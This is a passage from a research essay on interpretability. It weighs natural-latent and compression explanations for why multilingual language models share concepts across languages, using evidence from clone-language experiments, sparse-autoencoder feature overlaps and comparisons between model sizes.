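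*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* supplies part of the missing link. Its motivating question is what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. In our case, the mixture is the whole training corpus, and each language k has a share α_k. Suppose a latent is natural between the two halves of a document drawn from the whole corpus, and small changes in the shares don't spoil this. The theorem then implies that it is approximately natural within each language too. If its redundancy error over the whole corpus is ε, the error within language k is at most

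ε / α_k.

When ε = 0.01 bits, the error is at most 0.02 bits for a language that makes up half the corpus. For a language that makes up 1%, the limit is 1 bit, which is no guarantee for a yes-or-no fact.

However, the two halves of a document also share their language, so a natural latent for the whole corpus has to include it. For the earthquake reports, the latent has four values: English with an earthquake, English without one, and the same two for Swahili. A network could store the language and whether there was an earthquake as two separate facts, or it could store four unrelated labels. Both encodings carry the same information, so even a latent that covers both languages need not give them a shared earthquake concept.

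Real models also make only approximately the same predictions, and the theorem is much less robust to this than to errors in mediation and redundancy. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which X₁ and X₂ are each a million bits long. Alice is almost sure that X₂ is a copy of X₁, and Bob is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By the standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, but Alice's natural latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

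Constructing the latents in a special way brings Alice and Bob to within about 100 bits of agreement on what each value of a latent implies about the data, but one latent still carries about a million bits more than the other. We therefore can't infer matching latents from a small difference in loss, although the example is artificial and training on similar texts may never produce this kind of disagreement.

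A more basic objection is that Bob can use the English report itself as his latent. The report's words are already in the network's input, and they determine whether there was an earthquake, so the theorem holds even for a network that has no earthquake feature anywhere. To conclude that the network has such a feature, we also have to assume that it computes the latent explicitly and uses it in later steps.

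Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons to expect this but don't claim to prove either. A system with a bottleneck between its observations and its predictions should tend to pass on the smallest sufficient summary, which is the natural latent when one exists. A system whose individual inputs can be lost or corrupted should track whatever it can recover from many of them.

The bottleneck argument also relies on limited capacity, but the limit is on how much information the activations can carry, whereas the scarcity version of the compression account concerns the number of parameters. It's unclear how tight the bottleneck is in a language model that can access its internal states for every earlier token. The robustness argument doesn't require limited capacity of any kind, so it is the strongest reason to treat the natural-latent account as a rival to compression.

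### A recoverable latent is not a shared direction

Even if a network computes the latent explicitly, the theorem doesn't determine how the network stores it. Wentworth and Lorell treat latents as equivalent whenever each can be calculated from the other. For a gas near equilibrium, temperature and pressure together form a natural latent, and pressure and density form an equivalent one, because the gas law converts one pair into the other. Such a conversion can turn straight lines into curves, so a direction in one network's activations needn't correspond to a direction in another's.

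The difference is easiest to see with a layer of two neurons that stores both the language and whether there was an earthquake. Here are three possible codes:

| | English, earthquake | English, none | Spanish, earthquake | Spanish, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Reversed direction | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Separate copies | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

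In every row the four vectors are different, so we can recover the earthquake perfectly and the theorem is satisfied. But only the first row contains a shared feature, because going from no earthquake to an earthquake adds (2, 0) in both languages. With the reversed direction, it adds (2, 0) in English and (−2, 0) in Spanish. With separate copies, it adds (2, 0) in English and (0, 2) in Spanish.

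These codes give different results under a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the neurons. A probe trained only on the English vectors will rely on the first neuron. On Spanish texts, this probe is always right if the direction is shared and always wrong if it is reversed. If each language has a separate copy, the weighted sum is zero for every Spanish text.

Training the probe on both languages at once is a much weaker test, because the probe can succeed even when there are two features. For the separate copies, adding the two neurons gives the right answer in both languages. For the reversed code, no weighted sum works, but multiplying the two neurons gives the right answer every time.

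One theorem about neural networks comes closer to determining the geometry. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) covers a class of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. If two of these models give exactly the same output probabilities, and a further assumption holds, then an invertible linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. This map keeps parallel shifts parallel, so it can't turn a reversed code or separate copies into a shared direction. Two models that meet these conditions would therefore either both have the shared direction or both lack it, but the theorem doesn't determine which.

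The result applies to the representations from which a model computes its output, which may differ considerably from those in the middle of the network. It also no longer holds when the models' output probabilities match only closely, not exactly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* constructs pairs of models with nearly the same output probabilities but very dissimilar representations.

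An argument for straight, shared directions therefore has to come from how networks learn. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) studies this mathematically and also reports a measurement relevant to the codes in the table. For 18 translation directions, such as English to French, it compares how a small Gemma 4 model's activations shift between words and their translations. If the shift from "small" to "petit" equals the shift from "large" to "grand", the four words' activation vectors form a parallelogram, so the shift from "small" to "large" is also the same in both languages.

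Perfectly parallel shifts would score 1 on this measure and unrelated ones about 0. The average in the final layer was 0.207. Translation seems to have a common direction in this model, but the individual shifts mostly point in other directions. Shared concepts are hard to find in the final layer because the model is about to produce a word in a particular language. A low score there doesn't rule out shared features in earlier layers.

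The natural-latent account needs two assumptions here. The first is that the network encodes the latent linearly, along a direction, and the second is that it stores the latent once and uses that copy for every language. The second assumption can fail in practice. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) finds that models can learn separate internal copies of structure that several languages or formats share.

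### Predictions, and where they come from

The table shows which predictions follow from the theorems about natural latents alone and which also need the common-world assumption, explicit representation, linearity or a single copy.

| | From the theorems | With the added assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Nothing about the number of copies | Shared features persist in models with room for separate copies |
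| Data balance | A weaker guarantee for languages with a small share | A language's share doesn't matter once the model predicts it well |
| Concepts | Only variables that texts in both languages reveal | One feature for each of these, however common or rare |
| Geometry | Nothing | One direction for all languages |
| Separately trained models | Matching latents if the models make the same predictions about the same texts | Matching latents across languages, related by a linear map |

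Of the natural-latent account's predictions, the one about model size conflicts most directly with the scarcity version of the compression account. If robustness is the reason for representing the latent, that reason still applies in a larger model. But the natural-latent account doesn't predict what proportion of a model's features will be shared across languages. A larger model may learn more shared features and also many more features for details of particular languages, so the proportion could rise or fall.

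The account distinguishes a language's share of the corpus from how well the model has learned it. The theorem doesn't cover a language with too little text for the model to predict it well, so the account makes no firm prediction about that case. Once the model predicts the language well, doubling the amount of English text shouldn't separate the concepts the two languages share or merge more of them. Under the scarcity version, the same change would make separate copies harder to justify for the smaller language.

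Which concepts get shared features should depend on redundancy, not on how often the concepts occur. Spanish speakers choose between "tú" and "usted" depending on formality, while English speakers use "you" for both. A reader often can't recover the level of formality from a short English text, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a shared feature for it, even though the distinction is very common in Spanish. A rare event such as a volcanic eruption should have a shared feature, because it is obvious from texts in either language.

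Grammatical gender is an awkward case for the natural-latent account. The word for "table" is feminine in French and masculine in German, so nobody can infer one gender from the other, yet Brinkmann and colleagues found shared directions for gender. Articles and adjectives both reveal a noun's gender, so gender can be a natural latent in each language. But the two latents are different variables that work in a similar way, and a network that uses one direction for both is reusing structure. That fits the simplicity or pooling version of the compression account better than an explanation based on a common fact about the world.

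Separately trained models are closest to the situation that Wentworth and Lorell describe, because there are two separate agents. The account must assume a common world when it compares an English model with a German one, but not when it compares two English models that make the same predictions. To predict that a rotation will match the English and German models, as it did for Zhou and colleagues, the account must also assume that the map between them is linear and preserves lengths and angles.

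The earlier example gave a probability of 0.9 that a model with ample capacity would share features under the natural-latent account, which is generous. If explicit representation, linearity and a single copy each had an independent 0.9 chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be only about 0.73. Against the scarcity version's 0.2, the likelihood ratio would fall from 4.5 to about 3.6.

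The single-copy assumption is also hard to distinguish from the simplicity version of the compression account. If a model with spare capacity kept exact duplicates of a concept, the assumption would be wrong, but the theorem would still hold because the latent could be recovered from either copy.

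## Model size: does more room mean less sharing?

If a model grows while its training data stay the same, the scarcity version of the compression account predicts less sharing between languages, while the natural-latent account predicts that the shared features will persist. One way to test this is to train a small model and a large one on the same text and compare how much each shares across languages. An early experiment of this kind found less sharing in the larger model. Most later comparisons have found more, but they mostly use models that may differ in training as well as size, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

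### A cloned language in two sizes of BERT

BERT is an older kind of language model that learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, suggested that BERT represents different languages in similar ways because it has a limited number of parameters. To test this, they trained versions of BERT on an easy-to-read English New Testament of 228,000 words and on Fake-English, a clone of English they made by adding 2,048 to each English token's ID number.

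The small version had vectors of 64 dimensions and about 0.85 million parameters. The large one had the standard 768 dimensions and about 88 million parameters. Both had 12 layers, so the comparison changed the network's width but not its depth. The corpus contains 4,449 different words, so it takes about 12 bits to specify each word in the text and at most 5.5 million bits to specify the whole text in both languages. The large model could have memorized all of it by storing 0.06 bits per parameter. The small one would have needed about 6.5 bits per parameter, which is probably more than a parameter can hold in practice.

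Dufter and Schütze used two tests to measure how closely the languages matched. For word translation, they took the vector of an English token and checked whether its nearest neighbour among the Fake-English tokens was its own clone, and vice versa. For sentence retrieval, they did the same with the average vector of each sentence. They ran both tests on the input layer and on layer 8, and averaged the four accuracies into a score between 0 and 1. They left out a third test, word alignment, because even an untrained model scored 0.97 on it. If the Fake-English vectors were a rotated copy of the English ones, the score would be close to zero, so it is stricter than a test of whether the two sets of vectors can be aligned. However, it doesn't identify individual shared features.

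BERT's original design gives the two languages some common ground. They share the vectors that encode a token's position in the text, and special tokens such as the one that marks a missing word. Training also replaces a few words at random, sometimes with words from the other language. Dufter and Schütze removed these links and compared the two sizes again:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
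| Original design | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Separate position vectors and special tokens, no words from the other language | 0.12 | 0.00 |

In the original design, the extra room reduced the match but did not remove it. Both models retrieved 97% of sentences correctly at layer 8, and the large model did worse than the small one only on word translation. When each language had its own position vectors, the match disappeared almost completely in the large model but only partly in the small one.

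This fits the compression account's inequality fairly well. With a cloned language and plenty of room, g and m are both close to zero, so the outcome depends on where training starts. Shared position vectors seem to be enough of a common starting point for sharing to develop, and without them the large model learned the languages separately.

Dufter and Schütze list a limited number of parameters among the elements necessary for BERT to represent languages alike. A score of 0.58 in a model with this much spare room suggests that "necessary" is too strong. A small model isn't enough either. When they reversed the word order of Fake-English, the small model's score fell to 0.01, yet its perplexity on the training text (roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between) rose only from 9 to 11. If the model could fit the text almost as well without sharing, it may not have been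 very short of room. Howe and Wingate also found models in which separate copies competed for capacity and still didn't merge.

This experiment doesn't support the pooling version either. Dufter and Schütze used one half of the corpus for English and the other half for Fake-English, so each language had text that the other lacked. That should have made sharing more valuable, but the small model's score fell to 0.25. The model also fitted its training text less well, so the drop may partly reflect poorer learning.

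Two details make the size comparison harder to interpret. The large model trained with a learning rate 20 times lower, so the models differed in more than width. And most of the large model's match between the languages emerged only after it had started to overfit, when its predictions on new text were getting worse. Dufter and Schütze suggest that languages merge when a model has to use its parameters efficiently, but the large model can't have been short of parameters. The simplicity version explains this late rise better, because training included weight decay, which continues to act after the model has fitted its text.

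They then trained models on English, German and Hindi Wikipedia, and again found that removing the links between languages weakened transfer. Accuracy on a German test fell from 57% to 37%, where always giving the most common answer scores 33%. The small version performed poorly on this much text, so they used only the large one and did not test the effect of size on real languages.

*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) finds that adding translated texts to the training data makes little difference to how well languages align in fully trained models. It concludes that something else must encourage sharing and suggests a limited parameter budget as one example, but it doesn't compare models of different sizes. Pooling, simplicity and a common world could also encourage sharing, so the result gives little support to the scarcity version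 in particular.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku against a smaller model

The best-known result in the other direction comes from Lindsey and colleagues. They had Claude translate paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese. At each layer, they recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and which were active anywhere in its translation, then divided the number active in both by the number active in at least one. If 100 features are active in the English, 100 in the French and 60 in both, the overlap is 60 / 140, or about 0.43. As a baseline, they computed the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs, since some features will be active in almost any text.

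The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. Anthropic's "more than twice the proportion" comes from this comparison, but the company doesn't disclose either model's parameter count or amount of training text.

The meaning of "twice" depends on the baseline, which is the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Suppose the measured overlap rose from 0.20 in the smaller model to 0.42 in the larger one. If the baseline was 0.15 in both models, the excess due to shared meaning grew from 0.05 to 0.27. If the baseline rose from 0.15 to 0.35, the excess grew only from 0.05 to 0.07.

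Depth could produce a similar result. Suppose a model needs four layers to turn words into concepts and four more to turn concepts back into words, and shares features only in between. A 12-layer model would then have four shared layers, or 33%, and a 36-layer model would have 28, or 78%, even though both treat concepts in the same way. Comparing each model's most shared layer avoids this problem, which affects a single figure for the whole model.

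Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) also reports preliminary results in which the overlap increases with the length of the text. This could mean that stray activations accumulate, or that the model builds a fuller representation as it reads. The researchers compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. Last sentences tended to overlap more than first ones, even though they weren't longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, last sentences tended to overlap less. Both findings suggest a fuller representation, which is reassuring about the measure. But if understanding a text better raises the overlap within one model, a more capable model could also score higher because it understands the text better, regardless of its capacity pressure.

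### Other comparisons across sizes

Serbian allows a neater comparison because its speakers write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting a sentence from one script to the other preserves its meaning, but the two versions share no tokens. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used sparse autoencoders to compare the features active at the end of each version in five Gemma 3 models. The models range from 270 million parameters to 27 billion, which is well above the 8 billion typical of this research.

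The overlap between the two versions of a sentence rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while the overlap between unrelated sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The gap between the two overlaps grew from 0.08 to 0.44, and more than half of that growth came from the drop in overlap between unrelated sentences. Larger models shared somewhat more between the scripts and separated unrelated sentences much better.

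Karne also compared each sentence with a paraphrase in the other script, which is closer to translation because the wording changes as well as the characters. The raw overlap stayed between 0.47 and 0.49 at every size, but the excess over unrelated sentences rose from about 0.06 to 0.27, so whether sharing increased depends on the measure. Neither measure fell, although the scarcity version would have led us to expect a fall if the largest model had room to spare.

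Karne used sparse autoencoders with 65,536 entries for every model. If that was too few for a large model, distinct concepts could have been merged into one, making the model appear to share more than it does. But merging should also have raised the overlap between unrelated sentences, and that overlap fell. The study covers only 30 sets of sentences, one family of models and two scripts of a single language, and Karne didn't test whether the shared features affect what the models write.

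*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) studied two real languages, also with sparse autoencoders, and found a stronger bilingual tendency in larger models. Performance results agree with this finding. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes earlier work in which larger models transferred abilities between languages more efficiently. But a model could achieve better transfer in several ways, so this isn't direct evidence of shared features. The small models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* handled all their languages well, but that isn't direct evidence of shared features either.

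The trend is less clear for grammar. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects. They ran a model on a prompt with one subject, such as "I", and replaced the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, with its output for another subject, such as "he". If the model then favoured "speaks" over "speak", that head mattered for agreement. Repeating this for every head gives a map of the important heads for each language, and the correlation between two maps shows how far the two languages rely on the same heads. The correlation averaged 0.59 among languages with verb endings.

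Gidi and colleagues repeated the analysis on 12 models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, including five sizes of BLOOM and three of Qwen2. The correlation rose with size in some families, but in others it levelled off or changed only modestly. Some models with similar accuracy also differed noticeably in how much their maps overlapped. The researchers discard prompts on which a model gets the verb wrong, so a weak model's errors shouldn't directly lower its score. The study is only indirect evidence about shared features, because two languages can use the same head without using the same directions, but its mixed results are a reason not to assume that larger models always share more.

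### More parameters usually come with more data

Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a larger model may have more to learn as well as more room. A rough measure of capacity pressure is the amount to learn divided by the number of parameters. The table shows how this pressure changes when a model becomes ten times larger, under two assumptions about how much new material the extra text contains. The smaller model's pressure is set to 1.

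| Training text | The amount to learn grows in proportion to the text | Ten times the text has five times as much to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten times as much | 1 | 0.5 |
| A hundred times as much | 10 | 2.5 |

In the middle row, the number of tokens per parameter is constant, and the pressure may stay the same or fall by half, depending on how repetitive the text is. Nobody has measured this for shared concepts. If the text grows faster than the model, the larger model can be under more pressure than the smaller one. So we can't tell whether greater sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku contradicts the scarcity version without knowing how much text both models saw.

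The formula that Longpre and colleagues fitted to their training runs suggests instead that m falls as a model grows, however much data it gets. This is because the formula's term for limited capacity depends on the number of parameters and languages but not on the amount of text. If α were 0.3, a tenfold increase in parameters would make the benefit of one extra parameter about 20 times smaller. But this follows partly from writing capacity and data as separate terms, so that neither can affect the other. The formula also describes the total loss, and the trade-off for concepts could be different.

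More text also means longer training, which increases sharing even when the model's size doesn't change. *How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025) examined six stages in the training of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, mostly on English and Japanese. At each stage, the researchers sorted 32,768 sparse autoencoder features by the language of the texts that activated them most. Early on, most features responded to unrelated tokens in both languages. By the middle of training, more of them were specific to English or Japanese. Towards the end, features that responded to both languages became more common again, but they now responded to a shared meaning, such as defining a term.

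Sharing between languages also rises during training in the BLOOM models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) finds that the most influential features for grammatical tasks overlap more between languages as the 1-billion-parameter model trains, and Gidi and colleagues find the same for attention heads in a slightly larger BLOOM model. Comparing a small model early in training with a large model late in training could therefore show more sharing in the large one even if size had no effect.

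Advocates of the scarcity version can't fully explain the rise by saying that a model starts with spare room and fills it as it learns, although that would fit the order of events in the Japanese–English model. The match between languages also rose late in Dufter and Schütze's oversized BERT, which kept training on the same short text. And Zhou and colleagues found that models trained separately on single languages resemble each other more when each has more text, although a model saves no room by resembling another.

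Overall quality is hard to separate from size too. A model that understands little Chinese can't share many concepts between Chinese and English, which may partly explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gained most on pairs that include Chinese. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) shows that changing the tokenizer alone can have a similar effect. It compares vocabularies of 64,000 tokens built for 419, 20 or 5 languages, or for a single pair. Languages generally aligned better when the vocabulary covered fewer of them, though not every reduction helped. Facts also became readable in earlier layers, perhaps because the model had less work to do assembling words from fragments. A larger model may have the same advantage simply because it has more layers in which to do that work.

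### What each side can still say

An advocate of the scarcity version could attribute the rising trend to the extra data. This is plausible for Claude 3.5 Haiku but much less so for Gemma 3. The largest Gemma 3 model in Karne's comparison has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, so under either assumption in the table, it would have needed at least 100 times as much text to keep the pressure the same. If the smallest model had seen a trillion tokens, the largest would have needed at least 100 trillion, which seems far too many.

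A better reply is that the pressure to share fell, but even the largest model was still short of room. In the earlier example, a separate copy had a benefit of 0.0002, and using its parameters for something else had a benefit of 0.0005. If growth reduces the second figure only to 0.0003, sharing is still the better option. Models trained on trillions of tokens may never be large enough for separate copies to be the better use of parameters. Dufter and Schütze themselves doubted that anyone would in practice build a model with too many parameters for the 104 Wikipedias used to train one version of BERT.

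This rescues the scarcity version, but if every realistic model is short of room, the account explains sharing in all of them and predicts nothing about the differences between them. To make the account testable, someone has to show that a particular model has room to spare, for example by training a still larger model on the same text and finding that the loss hardly improves.

Sharing doesn't seem to have helped the large BERT predict. With separate position vectors, it kept its languages apart and had a perplexity of 254 on unseen text. With the original design, it matched the languages far better, but its perplexity was slightly worse, at 261. Defenders of the natural-latent account can say that the account applies only to models that predict well, and that the model with separate languages didn't. A BERT trained on 104 Wikipedias has a perplexity of about 46. Still, this evidence suggests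 that a model can keep two copies and predict just as well. That doesn't contradict the theorem, but it counts against the account's single-copy assumption.

They also can't claim every rise as a success, because their account doesn't predict the proportion of shared features. If the chance of seeing Anthropic's result is 0.6 under the natural-latent account and 0.5 under the scarcity version, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. A similar result in a model with proven spare room could reach the 3.6 or 4.5 calculated earlier. The ratio for Karne's comparison should fall somewhere in between, because capacity pressure almost certainly fell but may not have fallen far enough to leave spare room.

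Of these, only Dufter and Schütze's experiment used a model that clearly had spare capacity. Its results favour the scarcity version when the languages start with little in common, but the evidence is much weaker when the languages share position vectors. The experiment also used a tiny corpus and a language with no meanings of its own. A more decisive version would train models of equal depth on the same natural text in several languages, and widen them until extra parameters stopped lowering the loss. Researchers could then compare the models at equal accuracy and test whether removing a feature in one language damages the same concept in the others.

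## Data balance and exact copies of a language

If the model and the total amount of text stay the same and only the mix of languages changes, the scarcity version of the compression account predicts that sharing will be lowest between two equal languages, and higher when one language dominates or when there are many. This is because a separate copy of a concept is worthwhile only if p × g > m. With the earlier values of g = 0.002 and m = 0.0005, a language must supply more than a quarter of the tokens to meet this condition. Two equal languages would each meet it, since 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001. The smaller language in a 90/10 split wouldn't, and neither would any of ten equal languages. Adding languages also gives the model more to learn, which raises m.

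The pooling version predicts the same order for a different reason. If the total amount of text is fixed, a language with a small share has little text of its own, so it has more to gain from the others. Researchers could separate scarcity from pooling by adding languages without reducing the text in each, but most of the experiments below fix the total.

The simplicity version of the compression account predicts that data balance makes little difference to sharing. The natural-latent account predicts the same, but only for languages that the model predicts well, so its defenders could say that a minority language shares few features because the model predicts it poorly. Defenders of compression could explain either result, citing scarcity or pooling if sharing rises with imbalance and simplicity if it doesn't. A result about balance counts against compression only if its advocates say beforehand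 which version they mean.

### What exact copies test

A cloned language, such as Dufter and Schütze's Fake-English, has exactly the same grammar, word frequencies and meanings as the original but shares no tokens with it.

Because clones use every concept identically, g is zero, and the scarcity version predicts merging at any data balance as long as the network is short of room. The pooling and simplicity versions also predict merging. So does the natural-latent account, if the network stores each latent once, because the common-world assumption is true by construction. The clone also matches the original perfectly, since subtracting a fixed number from each of its token IDs gives the original's IDs, and everything the model has learned about the original then applies.

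Gradient descent may still struggle to find that match. At the start of training, the network has no information that any token in one copy corresponds to a token in the other. If it linked only "small" to its clone, the words around the clone would still be unfamiliar, so the link might hardly improve its predictions until many other tokens were matched too. Clones therefore test whether training finds a shared solution when one exists, as both accounts require.

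### Clones with unequal shares

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained models on 1.2 billion tokens of English books, assigning each passage at random to one of the clones. Most of the models had 85 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary. The researchers measured the effect of training on several clones together by token efficiency, which is the number of tokens a monolingual model would need to reach the same perplexity, divided by the number the multilingual model saw in that language. A score above 1 means that training on the other clones improved performance, and a score below 1 means that it reduced it. If clones merged completely, each would benefit from all the text, so a clone with a tenth of the data would score 10.

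We can turn this score into the value of a token from another clone, relative to a native token:

value = (token efficiency − 1) × p / (1 − p)

A value of 100% means that text in another clone is as useful as native text, and 0% means that it's no use. The value is net of any harm from competition for room.

| Training data | Clone measured | Perplexity | Token efficiency | Efficiency if fully merged | Value of a token from another clone |
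|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clones, 50% each | Either | 26.1 | 0.89 | 2 | −11% |
| Two clones, 90% and 10% | The rarer one | 32.8 | 2.08 | 10 | 12% |
| Ten clones, 10% each | Any | about 35.6 | about 1.7 | 10 | 8% |
| Ten clones, one with 50% | A rarer one | 33.4 | 3.56 | 18 | 15% |

When the text was split equally between two clones, training on both gave worse results than training on one clone's half alone. The bilingual model reached a perplexity of 26.1, compared with 25.3 for a monolingual model trained on half the text and 21.9 for one trained on all of it. With a 90/10 split, the bilingual model did far better on the rarer clone than a monolingual model trained on the same 120 million tokens, which reached 48.4, but it still missed most of the possible gain.

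Schäfer and colleagues also compared the gradients for matching passages, meaning the directions in which training on each passage would push the parameters. Their average cosine similarity was 0.07 in the balanced model and 0.53 in the 90/10 model, so a training step on one clone was much more likely to help the other in the 90/10 model. The vectors for matching tokens had a similarity of 0.02 in the balanced model and 0.28 under strong imbalance.

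The proposed explanation is that a dominant language leads the network to use the same components for both clones. This resembles the earlier argument that shared features arise through reuse. Schäfer and colleagues don't establish why dominance has this effect. The reason may be timing. In a balanced model, the two clones' features develop at the same pace, whereas in a 90/10 model the common clone's features are already useful when the rare clone's have barely begun to form.

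An experiment that changed only the order of the text supports the idea that timing matters. The model saw a 90/10 mix for the first half of training and a 10/90 mix for the second, so each clone supplied half of the tokens overall. With 3.6 billion tokens, perplexity was 21.5 for the first clone and 19.3 for the second, compared with 22.2 for both when the mix stayed at 50/50. The second clone may have improved only because it appeared more often near the end, but that can't explain why the first improved too. Both models had the same capacity and the same amount of text, so neither limited capacity nor the natural-latent theorem explains the difference.

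Some exposure to both clones throughout training seems necessary. When the model was trained on only the first clone and then only the second, it forgot the first completely. It also learned the second less well than a monolingual model trained on the same amount of text, perhaps because the learning rate was lower by then.

Schäfer and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may have led the ten equal clones to share more than the two equal ones did. Pooling data across clones could explain the difference just as well, since each of the ten had only 120 million tokens instead of 600 million. The effect of model size doesn't clearly fit either explanation. The rare clone gained more from imbalance in an 11-million-parameter model than in the standard one, as expected if limited capacity encourages sharing, but it also gained more in a model with about 300 million parameters. Training on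 twice as much text raised the rare clone's token efficiency above 3, although pooling should matter less when a clone has more text of its own.

English and French gave weaker results. With separate vocabularies and a 90/10 split, French had a token efficiency of 1.05, so an English token was worth only about 0.6% of a French one. Merging the entries that the two vocabularies shared raised the efficiency to 1.27 and the value of an English token to 3% of a French one. Larger models nearly doubled the efficiency, but with longer training it fell below 1.

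Imbalance also didn't make the model's internal states or gradients for English and French clearly more similar, and none of the language mixes that changed during training improved performance in both languages. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that models this small may depend on surface patterns, which clones share but English and French mostly don't. If so, larger models might benefit more from imbalance, but the largest model tested had only about 336 million parameters.

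### Up to eight equal copies

Howe and Wingate trained models on up to eight equal copies of English, at six sizes from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters. Every model saw roughly 131 billion tokens, at least six times the compute-optimal amount for its size, so too little training is unlikely to explain a failure to merge the copies.

In one case, a 41.9-million-parameter model with eight copies needed 5.0 times as many steps as a single-copy model to reach the same loss. If the copies shared nothing and the model had ample capacity, it would need eight times as many steps, because each copy supplies an eighth of the text. At five times the steps, the model had seen 5/8 as much text in each copy as the single-copy model needed. Its token efficiency was therefore 1.6, which makes a token from another copy worth about 9% of a native one. Schäfer and colleagues' ten equal clones give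 almost the same figure, 8%, so the copies in both experiments seem to have been mostly, but not entirely, separate.

The final loss rose with the number of copies at every model size. In a 14.7-million-parameter model, two copies raised the perplexity by about 17% and four copies by about 36%. To test whether the copies were competing for capacity, Howe and Wingate replaced the second copy with other material. Random tokens did no lasting harm to the model's performance on English, but Russian text and a second copy of English both did. The model was evidently using capacity for structure it had already learned. The scarcity version predicts merging most clearly in this situation, where m is above zero and g is zero, but ordinary training didn't merge the copies.

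A merged solution did exist, but standard training didn't reach one from ordinary random starting values. When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens identical vectors at the start and then let them change freely, models with two or eight copies learned as efficiently as a model with one. They also duplicated the vocabulary of a trained single-copy model, and after further training equal to 2% of the original, it handled two, four or eight copies without any loss in performance. Standard training can evidently stay at a merged solution if it starts near one.

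In some runs, part of the training text was translation data, in which a passage in one copy of the language was followed by the same passage in another. The models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but for most numbers of copies their loss on ordinary text hardly improved. It dropped suddenly only with eight copies and enough translation data. In the model with about 1 billion parameters and eight copies, perplexity changed little until translations made up half of the data. It then fell from about 42–55% above the single-copy model's to about 21–27% above it. With two copies at that size, more translation data made performance slightly worse.

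A network can therefore encode that two tokens correspond without using one feature for both. This counts somewhat against the natural-latent account's single-copy assumption. Unlike most multilingual models, these were regularly trained to predict a text in one language from the same text in another, yet they didn't merge the copies.

Weight decay, which the simplicity version often relies on, did very little by itself. Across five strengths and two to eight copies, the final loss of the 14.7-million-parameter models varied by less than 0.03, compared with a two-copy penalty of about 0.15. But when translations made up three-quarters of the data, strong weight decay made the sudden drop in loss start at six copies instead of eight. At five copies, it didn't help at any strength. Even at six copies, the activations for matching text did not become clearly more similar, so the lower loss doesn't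 prove that the copies began to share directions.

An extra training objective that rewarded similar activations for matching text had a similar threshold. It removed about 83% of the penalty with six or eight copies, 26% with four and none with two. A more demanding version, which compared each passage with 512 others at a time, removed about 43% of the two-copy penalty. Howe and Wingate don't explain this pattern. The scarcity version could explain it, since more copies put more pressure on capacity, but the pressure would have to work only when something else helps the model match the copies. Pooling is a less plausible explanation here, because even with eight copies, each one supplied about 16 billion tokens.

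They ran each of these configurations only once, so some of the exact thresholds could shift with different random starting values. They argue that the trends are reliable because similar results appear across many settings and several model sizes. The models were trained with a low learning rate and read only 64 tokens at a time, which limited the context available for identifying which tokens matched.

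Howe and Wingate also tested real languages, training models of 87 to 620 million parameters on Wikipedia text, with 767 million tokens each of English and Chinese. They compared models trained on English alone, on both languages with an ordinary shared vocabulary, and on both with separate vocabularies. The shared-vocabulary models had an English loss much closer to the separate-vocabulary models' than to the English-only models', and the remaining gap shrank during training. Howe and Wingate take this as preliminary evidence that small models keep the two languages largely apart.

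That conclusion assumes that a model with separate vocabularies shares nothing between languages. English and Chinese already have few tokens in common, so separating their vocabularies might change little even in a model that shares concepts. The larger models also had too little training for their size, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about larger multilingual models.

Their last experiment used two formats instead of two languages. A 35-million-parameter model learned facts about 15,000 invented people from biographies, from question-and-answer pairs, or from both. Averaged over three runs, its recall in the biography format was 83.8% when it trained on biographies alone. Adding the question-and-answer pairs reduced this to 51.5% if each format had its own tokens and to 18.8% if they shared tokens. Both formats contained the same facts, so storing them together would have saved a lot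 of room. The formats competed instead, even with shared tokens, so shared tokens aren't always enough to make a model share what it stores.

### Which links between languages matter

A model could reach a low loss while keeping the clones partly separate, so it helps to test directly whether knowledge crosses between them. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text, for example that a fictional company sells silver-plated bicycles. They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language and estimated how much an exposure in one language improved answers in the other, compared with an exposure in the same language as the answers.

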